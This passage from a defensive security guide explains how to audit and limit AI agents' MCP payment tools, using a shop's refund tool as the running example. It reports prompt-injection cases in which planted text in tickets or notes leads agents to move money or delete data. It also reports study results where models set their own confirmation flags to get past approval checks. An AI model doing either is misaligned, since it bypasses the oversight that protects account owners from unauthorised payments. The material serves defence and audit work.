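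The 131 tools the extractor missed are a problem for anyone who collects definitions from source code. Requesting `tools/list` from a live server would avoid most of these misses, because the server would normally list tools registered through a wrapper like any others.

The reference labels may be slightly too severe. Two people checked 60 tools that the language models had labeled in the main study. They were sure about 56 of them, and agreed with the models about whether the tool was destructive for 51 of those. In all five disagreements, the models had labeled an action as destructive when the people considered it reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Some of the 265 misses are therefore probably harmless, but too few to make the extractor reliable.

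Yao and colleagues also built test cases whose correct answers they already knew. They copied 23 repositories, edited the confirmation code or annotations of 20 tools, left four tools unchanged as controls and wrote 30 artificial servers. Some edits were hard to spot, such as moving a decisive line into a helper function. Both language models gave the right answer in every case. The test covered how tools ask for confirmation, so it doesn't measure how well the models recognize payments.

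### Mistakes in a published catalogue

PolicyLayer's catalogue shows tool descriptions next to its ratings, so anyone can compare the two. PolicyLayer's *authorizePayment* classifies a wallet tool from the company Finance District as a low-risk read operation and suggests a rule that always allows it, but the tool's description says that it authorizes an x402 payment. According to Finance District's *finance-district*, a set of instructions for agents that use the company's command-line program, the call returns a signed payment payload, which the agent attaches to its next request in order to pay for a service.

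For a payment audit, the "read" label is a mistake. OpenSea's *x402 Micropayments* explains that the message the tool signs authorizes a transfer of USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. A wallet's owner would want to know about that authorization before anyone uses it. The label does have some basis, because a call that only signs moves no money. Fireblocks' *x402 agent*, which describes another company's tool for the same protocol, explains that signing happens off the blockchain and that the agent never submits a transaction itself.

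The mistake could be expensive. PolicyLayer's *Finance District*, the page for the whole server, suggests limiting the tool to 60 calls a minute to control costs, which would still let an agent sign 60 payments a minute. The company's instructions also mention `getX402Content`, which completes the whole payment in one command. If the MCP server offers that tool too, PolicyLayer must have listed it as read-only, because the page names all seven tools in the other categories. (The pseudocode might do no better on `authorizePayment`. Its word list includes "pay" but not "payment", so it would have to find an amount among the arguments.)

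The catalogue also overstates some risks. PolicyLayer's *refresh_wallet_balance* rates a tool from RealOpen, a service for buying real estate with cryptocurrency, as destructive and critical, and warns that it can permanently delete data. The tool's description says that it fetches a wallet's current balance and updates the stored record, keeping the old balance if the fetch returns nothing. An author could defensibly set `destructiveHint` to `true` because the tool overwrites a value, but nothing in the description supports the warning about deletion, and the tool doesn't move money. PolicyLayer's *Critical-risk tools in Mcp Server* puts it at the same level as `remove_wallet`, which deletes a wallet's record and balance history.

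Finance District's `onboardingAssistant` looks like another false alarm. PolicyLayer lists it as destructive, but it is described as an interactive setup guide on RNWY, which also lists Finance District's tools.

RealOpen's server also shows how a collection can be incomplete. PolicyLayer lists 19 tools, but Glama's *mcp-server* lists 17 and omits `refresh_wallet_balance` and `remove_wallet`. According to Glama's review, the server has no tool for deleting wallets. The two catalogues may have collected their lists on different dates or from different addresses, since PolicyLayer gives one address for the server and RealOpen gives Claude users another. An auditor should query the address that the agent uses. Nine of the 17 tools in Glama's copy also have no description.

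### How many flags are right

An auditor needs a random sample to estimate the error rate, because hand-picked mistakes don't show how common mistakes are. The auditor also has to account for how rare payment tools are.

Suppose 8% of 10,000 servers can make payments, which is close to the share in Stein's data. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of the payment servers and correctly clears 95% of the others. (Both accuracy figures are invented.)

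| | Can pay | Can't pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 720 | 460 | 1,180 |
| Cleared | 80 | 8,740 | 8,820 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Only 720 of the 1,180 flags are right, or 61%, although the classifier is right about at least 90% of the servers in each group. There are so many more servers without payment functions that a 5% error rate among them produces 460 false alarms. In general, the share of flags that are right is

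$$\frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)(1-c)}$$

where $b$ is the share of servers that can pay, $s$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $c$ the share of the others that it clears.

The same classifier's flags would be right much less or much more often in other collections. In PolicyLayer's catalogue, about 1.3% of tools move money, and only about 19% of the flags would be right. In the shop, two of the five tools send money out, so $b$ is 40% and about 92% of the flags would be right. An accuracy figure from one collection is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a flag in another. Unsurprisingly, many alarms from real scanners are also wrong. Afsar cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which manual checks confirmed fewer than half of a sample of alerts from MCP security scanners.

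The 80 missed servers are the more dangerous error, and they are hard to find because they make up less than 1% of the cleared servers. An auditor who checked 100 cleared servers at random would have about a 40% chance of finding no missed payment servers, and would need to check about 330 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. For an agent with five tools, or even fifty, it is easier to read every definition.

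### When the definition understates the tool

Suppose the code behind `get_order` also issues a refund when a parcel is more than 30 days late, but its description is still "Read one order." The schema checks would classify the tool as a reader, the auditor would give it a risk score of 1, and the path search would not mark it as a tool that moves money. The comparison with the task would correctly find that the agent needs it. The tool would pass every stage of the audit because of one false description, and each stage's result would seem to confirm the previous one.

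The model would be misled as well. It might call `get_order` several times in one conversation, since reading an order seems harmless.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* found mismatches between description and code in 9.93% of tools and sorted them by type. In the most common type, which made up 35.4% of mismatches, the description listed a function that the code lacked. This usually makes an audit too cautious, so the overall rate overstates how often tools do things their descriptions omit. Undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere, made up 24.8% of mismatches. Other tools had functions that their descriptions left out.

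However, a tool description is dangerous if it claims a safeguard that the code lacks. One tool in the study submits orders to the MAX cryptocurrency exchange. Its description says the user must explicitly approve each order first, but the code submits the order without requesting approval. An auditor who believed the description would record an approval step that doesn't exist.

The study found these mismatches with DCIChecker, a program that collects a tool's code, including the helper functions it calls, and asks a language model to compare it with the definition. The wording of the question had a large effect. On 400 real tools with labels checked by people, the model found only 47% of the mismatches when asked whether the definition and the code were consistent. It found all of them when asked whether they were inconsistent, but 21% of the alarms were false. DCIChecker asks both questions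 and has the model settle disagreements, which arose for 38% of the tools. This found 97% of the mismatches, and 4% of the alarms were false. An auditor who uses a model to classify payment tools could try this too, asking both whether a tool is harmless and whether it could move money.

DCIChecker's detection rate is probably lower than 97% in ordinary use. The researchers sampled 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had cleared, although it had cleared about eight times as many tools as it flagged. They found five missed mismatches among the 200 cleared tools. If the same rate held for all 15,123 cleared tools, DCIChecker would have missed about 378 mismatches, and its detection rate would be about 83%. This estimate is based on only five misses, so the real figure could be quite different.

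Vague definitions were the hardest to detect. In a separate test with artificial mismatches, DCIChecker found 26 of the 40 vague definitions and 237 of the 240 other mismatches.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, studied the same gap across 10,240 servers. They focused mainly on behavior that is in the code but missing from the description, the kind of mismatch that matters most for finding hidden payments.

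### What code analysis and sandboxed runs add

Researchers at Brown University have built a prototype that checks a tool's code instead of relying on its description. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `write_file` tool described only as writing content to a file, although its code also sends the size of that content to a metrics service.

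The prototype traces how data moves through a tool's code and lists every effect the tool could have. For `write_file`, the list includes a network connection, so a user who works on confidential code can block the tool. This analysis needs no language model and doesn't run the tool, but it can't determine which file a given call will write to. The tool's developer therefore wraps each risky operation in a small sandbox, which checks the actual path or internet address during the call. A second analysis of the code confirms that the developer used the sandboxes and didn't tamper with their settings.

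Adam and colleagues compared four setups on three scenarios. Each scenario had one version in which the agent did what the user wanted and another in which something went wrong.

| Setup | Harmful versions blocked | Intended versions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole server | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

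The evaluation is only a first demonstration because it uses three scenarios written by the system's own designers. The prototype also handles only Rust, while many MCP servers use Python or JavaScript, which are harder to analyze reliably.

For payments, a more serious limit is that the prototype controls web access by domain. If the shop's server used one payment provider both to look up charges and to send payouts, both requests would go to the same domain. To tell them apart, the auditor would also need to know which of the provider's addresses moves money.

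Guarnelli, who developed a code scanner, reports in *What I found scanning 3 AI agent codebases for unguarded tool calls* that about 30% of the findings in an early sample from one codebase were false. The scanner had recorded a database deletion because the word "sandbox" contains "db". It also looks for safeguards only near the call, so it would miss an approval step in another file. Guarnelli added a regression test for each of these mistakes, which is good practice for anyone who maintains payment rules.

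A sandboxed run can reveal behavior that doesn't appear in the tool's definition or the code analysis. For the shop, the auditor could connect a copy of the server to a copy of the order database and to the payment provider's test mode. The auditor would record every order and balance before and after calling `get_order`, then compare the two records. A canceled order or an unexpected refund would show that the description was false, even if the tool's reply looked normal. Sandboxing can work well where code rules fail. For example, mcp-sec-audit's sandbox flagged all nine vulnerable servers, while its static rules flagged only two.

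However, if `get_order` refunds only late parcels, a test with a recent order would miss the refund. The auditor could read the code first to find this condition, then test with a late order.

### Why remote servers are hard to check

Neither method works well if the server runs on someone else's computers. RealOpen's users, for example, connect by pasting a web address into Claude and signing in. The server's code never reaches their machines, and companies often keep such code private. Glama names a GitHub repository for RealOpen's server, but the version users connect to may differ. The operator could also change the code without changing any tool definition, and comparing hashes of the definitions would not detect the change.

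This problem is growing. Afsar counted the servers in the official registry twice, 39 days apart, and the share available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7%. Remote servers may also disappear before anyone can repeat a test. Afsar cites an audit by Padilla in which 41.6% of confirmed internet-facing servers disappeared between measurements three days apart.

Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware on the server proves that the running program matches the analyzed code. This would require the operator's cooperation. Without it, the auditor can ask for a test account and check its balance before and after each call, though the operator may run different code for test accounts. The auditor should mark such a server's tool definitions as unverified, especially those that describe a tool as read-only or as requiring approval before it pays.

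## Narrowing, removing and gating the risky tools

The comparison with the task found two tools that the shop's agent doesn't need, `create_payout` and `create_payment_link`, and a refund tool that accepts amounts that are too large. The shop can fix these problems in five ways, listed here from strongest to weakest:

| Remedy | What stops a bad call | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool | The agent has nothing to call | The task never needs the tool |
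| Restrict the credential | The payment provider refuses | One tool covers more actions than the task needs |
| Narrow the schema and enforce it | The server refuses | The task needs the tool, but only within limits |
| Split preview from execution | Someone else has to complete the payment | The agent only needs to prepare payments |
| Require approval | A person says no | Legitimate calls vary too much for a fixed rule |

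The first three remedies work regardless of what the model writes or whether anyone is watching. An approval works only if a person reads the request, so it is best kept for calls that the other remedies can't rule out.

### Removing tools and restricting keys

The shop runs its own server, so its developer can delete `create_payout` and `create_payment_link` there, and no host will ever receive their definitions. A team that uses someone else's server has to remove tools in the host. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, a guide for the coding agent Codex, describes a setting for this:

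```toml
[mcp_servers.shop]
url = "https://shop.example/mcp"
enabled_tools = ["get_order", "search_tickets", "create_refund"]
```

Codex also has a `disabled_tools` list, but a list of permitted tools is safer because it keeps out any tool that the server adds later.

Some settings appear to remove a tool but leave it in place. In Anthropic's developer settings, `allowed_tools` lists the tools that run without approval. Tools missing from that list still exist, and other settings decide whether they run. A developer who listed the three tools above could easily believe that `create_payout` was gone. A deny rule is more reliable because, according to Anthropic, deny rules in Claude Code block a tool in every permission mode, including the one that bypasses permission checks.

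A tool that does dangerous work can't be removed if it also does necessary work. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists a tool, `stripe_api_write`, that creates refunds but also cancels subscriptions and creates coupons. A shop that needs refunds must keep the whole tool and instead limit the permissions of the key that the server uses.

Stripe's *API keys* distinguishes secret keys, which have unrestricted permissions, from restricted keys, whose permissions the account's owner chooses. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* explains that a request returns an error if the restricted key lacks the permission for it. The shop's key should allow only refunds and the lookups they require. From December 2026, Stripe's MCP server will reject secret keys and any restricted key that its owner hasn't tagged as an agent's, but an owner can still give a tagged key more permissions than the agent needs.

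Restricting the key makes sense even after removing the payout tool, because the provider would then also reject a payout the agent sent through a shell.

### The refund tool before and after

The agent needs `create_refund`, so the shop has to narrow it. This is the original definition, without its output schema:

```json
{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "description": "Send money from an earlier charge back to whoever paid it.",
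  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "charge_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["charge_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

And this is the revised one:

```json
{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "description": "Refund up to $200 of an earlier charge to whoever paid it.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
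      "charge_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 1,
        "maximum": 20000,
        "description": "Amount in US cents"
      }
    },
    "required": ["charge_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The amount in the new schema is in cents, so the developer has to change the server's code at the same time. If the code still treated the amount as dollars, the new maximum would allow a refund of $20,000.

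The server also has to enforce the limit, and it can check things that a schema can't express:

```
on create_refund(charge_id, amount):
    if amount is not a whole number from 1 to 20000:
        refuse
    if the charge belongs to a different customer:
        refuse
    if earlier refunds of this charge + amount > 20000:
        refuse
    send the refund
```

The second check needs the identity of the customer in the conversation. The server should get it from the host's record of the ticket, because a value supplied by the model could come from a planted instruction. The third check stops repeated refunds of one charge from exceeding $200 in total.

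With the same 10 refunds an hour and 8 hours until someone notices, the loss bound is now

$$\min(80{,}000,\; 200 \times 10 \times 8) = 16{,}000$$

dollars, down from $80,000. Removing `create_payout` was necessary for this result, because a single payout could have emptied the account whatever the limit on refunds. The agent's highest risk score falls from 5 to 3.

A path from `search_tickets` to `create_refund` remains, so a planted instruction could still cause a refund. The shop could reduce the bound further, to $4,800, by lowering the hourly limit to 3 refunds, but customers might then have to wait on a busy day.

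### Previews and confirmation flags

The shop could also split the refund tool in two. `preview_refund` would return the customer's name, the amount and a preview ID without moving any money, and a second step would send the refund. This can catch honest mistakes, such as refunding the wrong charge, because the details appear before the money leaves.

The split protects against a manipulated agent only if the agent can't perform the second step itself. Many servers have a weaker version, in which the tool doesn't act until the model repeats the call with an argument such as `confirm: true`. Yao and colleagues tested this with a harmless server that stored notes. The user asked the agent to delete one note, and the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another. Models tried to delete the second note in 169 runs where the planted text didn't mention the confirmation argument.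 In 127 of those, they set the argument themselves and the deletion succeeded.

A safer design leaves the second step to a person outside the conversation. Schlacht's *Approving agent-initiated transfers* describes how the finance service Sequence does this. The agent sets up a transfer, Sequence returns an approval link, and no money moves until the account's owner approves. The shop's agent could similarly queue refunds above $200 for staff to approve.

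### Why a schema can't show whether anyone is asked

The new `create_refund` definition would be the same whether or not a human had to approve each call. Depending on its settings, the host can prompt the user for approval before it forwards the call. The server can also get approval through elicitation, a request that the host relays to the user, if the server's code does this and the host supports it.

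Harness' *Approvals and safety* documents a software delivery server whose tools for creating, updating, deleting and executing things prompt the user for confirmation through elicitation. If the host doesn't support elicitation, the delete tool won't run, but the other three run without the prompt. According to the page, Cursor supports elicitation but Claude Desktop does not yet, so the same update call could require confirmation in Cursor and run without the server's prompt in Claude Desktop.

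Developers can switch off the host's approval step just as easily. With OpenAI's API, the developer sets `require_approval` in the request that starts the model, and one official example sets it to `never`. To find out whether anyone will be asked for approval, an auditor has to examine both the server's code and the host's configuration.

### What servers and hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues examined both sides in source code. They sorted destructive tools, including those that move money, into five tiers by the confirmation the server requires under its default settings.

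| Tier | Server-side confirmation | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | None, and no destructive annotation | 70% |
| T1 | A destructive annotation only | 20% |
| T2 | One that the model can satisfy itself, such as a flag | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a human has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval 82–95%) are therefore in T0 or T1 and have no server-side confirmation. This estimate uses the audit of 40 repositories to account for tools that the extractor missed. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, since the interval for T0 alone is 43–88%.

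Servers that ask the user to confirm an action often allow it without the user's answer when the host can't relay the question. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that by default use elicitation before a destructive action. In that case, 30 of them proceed anyway, 100 accept a flag from the model instead, and 38 refuse.

The host therefore usually determines whether a human sees the call. Of 41 popular open-source hosts and agent SDKs (libraries for building agents), 32 have no approval step by default, including Cline, LibreChat, n8n and all 16 SDKs. Seven hosts, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, prompt for approval before ordinary calls. Codex CLI uses the tool's annotations to determine whether to prompt, and Qwen Code uses a language model. If the shop built its agent with an SDK, it should assume that nobody approves refunds until a developer turns approval on. Twelve of the 16 SDKs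 have an approval option or a hook for adding an approval step.

Yao and colleagues paired each sampled destructive tool with each of 25 host applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowered this to 47.5%, so the figure depends heavily on the choice of hosts. Both percentages are shares of tool-application pairs, so they give little indication of how many real calls go unapproved.

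In the test with notes, four of five low-cost models, running through four SDKs with default settings and without approval prompts, carried out the planted deletion in 479 of 960 runs. The fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. In separate runs with an ordinary deletion request, Codex CLI and Crush both showed an approval dialog before the call reached the server, and canceling it prevented the deletion.

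### How hosts use annotations

In ChatGPT's developer mode, write actions require confirmation by default. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT respects `readOnlyHint` and treats any tool without it as a write action. The shop's unannotated `get_order` would therefore trigger a confirmation prompt, while a payout tool falsely marked as read-only might not.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a tool marked destructive, even if the tool is also marked read-only. But Yao and colleagues found that Codex CLI by default skips the prompt for tools marked both non-destructive and closed-world. The earlier `create_payout` example was misleadingly annotated with both values, so its payouts would have run without a prompt. Vaughan (2026), in *The Writes Mode*, describes a newer Codex setting that prompts for every tool not marked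 read-only. This setting would have prompted for approval before these payouts, because the example correctly set `readOnlyHint` to `false`.

According to Docker's *Permissions*, the company's agent software first applies the user's own rules for denying or allowing a tool. If no rule matches, it judges whether the call is safe, based partly on the tool's read-only annotation, and the session's safety mode determines what happens.

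These hosts are exceptions in how they handle the destructive hint. In 39 of the 41 hosts that Yao and colleagues examined, setting it made no difference to an ordinary call. The shop should still annotate `create_refund` accurately, but it shouldn't rely on the annotation to produce a prompt. Naming the tool in the host's settings is safer. In Codex, the shop can set the tool's `approval_mode` to `prompt`. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a setting that makes a named tool always require manual approval and removes the option to auto-approve it from the dialog. The same page describes an "Allow all" level that runs every call without confirmation, so it is worth testing which setting takes precedence.

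### When people approve by habit

An approval prompt is only useful if someone reads it. People who approve dozens of harmless calls a day may stop reading the prompts and approve a harmful call too.

There is little direct evidence about how users respond to agents' approval prompts. Yao and colleagues recorded whether a human decision exists, but didn't measure whether users read the prompts. They cite a 2013 study in which Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt recorded over 25 million browser security warnings. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a quarter of its malware and phishing warnings. One plausible explanation is that people learn to dismiss the kind of warning that is usually a false alarm, and a prompt on every tool call would become that kind.

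Some people also want to turn confirmation prompts off. In *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?*, a user of Google's coding tool complains that it asks for confirmation every time an agent writes to a log. This is one person's complaint, but the Model Context Protocol blog also reports that developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes.

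More prompting can burden users with unnecessary approvals. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every host prompted unless a tool's annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive. The share of pairs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%, but users would also have to approve 82.6% of the pairs in which the extractor had wrongly flagged a harmless tool, up from 32.5%.

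Suppose the shop's agent makes 600 lookups and 20 refunds a day. If the host prompted for every call, about one prompt in 31 would involve money. If it prompted only for refunds, a staff member would see 20 requests a day, all of them worth reading. The prompt should show the customer, the amount and the reason, because a reviewer who sees only "Allow `create_refund`?" has nothing to check.

Remembered approvals also need care. Users can have ChatGPT remember their choice for a tool for the rest of a conversation, so someone who approved a $15 refund this way would also have approved a later one for $200.

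Some hosts now use a second model to reduce the number of approval prompts. Codex can send approval requests to a reviewer agent, which denies critical-risk actions and requires clear user authorization for high-risk ones. VS Code has a similar option, and its documentation warns that the model can make mistakes. A reviewer model isn't subject to approval fatigue, but an attacker may be able to mislead it with the same text that misled the agent, so I would not let one approve payments alone.

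### Limits at the payment provider

Payment providers can require approval even if neither the host nor the server does. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes rules that hold or block an action depending on its amount, who requested it or how many requests were made in a given period. Stripe applies default rules to agent-tagged keys for actions including refunds and payouts. When an agent triggers such a rule, it receives an error, and a designated reviewer decides whether the action goes ahead.

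For the shop, one rule could require approval if a refund exceeds $50 or if the agent has requested more than 5 refunds in an hour. Both conditions should be in the same rule, since Stripe allows only one active rule per action. Refunds that nobody approves could then reach at most

$$50 \times 5 \times 8 = 2{,}000$$

dollars overnight. The $16,000 bound still applies if the reviewer approves everything out of habit, so the server's limit remains necessary. An administrator can also edit or delete Stripe's default rules, and the tool definitions would look no different afterwards.

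Stripe has a separate confirmation step for agents that act through a person's login. The person has 24 hours to open a link, review the request and approve it. Confirmation depends on the action as well as the tool, so creating a refund with `stripe_api_write` requires it, but some other actions with that tool don't. `send_money` also requires confirmation, but `setup_recipient`, which prepares the recipient's account, is not marked as requiring it. The reviewer should therefore check the recipient when approving the payment, because this may be the first time anyone has checked it.

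Other providers offer similar controls. *Configure account rules*, from the payment company Checkout.com, describes an approval step for refunds above a chosen threshold. With spending mandates, such as those in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a customer digitally signs a statement of what an agent may buy and on what terms, which a merchant or payment company can check. Mandates are designed for agents that shop on someone's behalf, so they wouldn't help with the shop's refunds.

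### Checking definitions in the build pipeline

The shop's tool definitions are now much safer, but a developer could undo this by deleting one line of the schema. The shop can guard against such changes in its build pipeline, the automated checks that run before new software goes live. The pipeline hashes each tool definition and compares the result with the stored hash of the last reviewed version.

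```
approved = stored hashes, by server and tool name
current  = complete tool list from every server

if any server did not return its complete list:
    fail the build

changed = tools in current whose hash is not in approved
if changed is not empty:
    rerun the schema checks, path search and task comparison

for each tool t in changed:
    if t can move money, is open-ended or is unclear:
        fail the build until a reviewer approves t
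    else if t creates a new path to a money tool:
        fail the build until a reviewer approves t
    else:
        store the new hash
```

The build fails if someone adds a payment tool or removes the `maximum` from `create_refund`. It also fails if someone adds a tool that reads customers' emails, because that tool creates another path to `create_refund`.

The hash should cover the whole tool definition, including the description and annotations, because these influence the model and the host. The program should put the JSON keys in a fixed order before hashing, so that a server returning the same fields in a different order doesn't cause a false alarm. Someone other than the person who made a change should approve it.

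The host's approval settings and the key's permissions are also worth keeping under the same review, since changing either can change what the agent does without changing a tool definition. The pipeline can also test the server's limit by requesting a refund of 20,001 cents in the payment provider's test environment and failing the build unless the server itself refuses.

A build check alone doesn't catch changes made on a remote server between builds. The shop should also run the check on a schedule and have the host accept only the tools on the shop's list. Refreshing an app in ChatGPT also retrieves new tools and descriptions, so the shop should repeat the check then too.

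Hashes are least useful for broad tools such as `stripe_api_write`. If Stripe added another payment action to it, the tool's definition and hash could stay the same. A restricted key would still block the new action unless the key already had permission for it.
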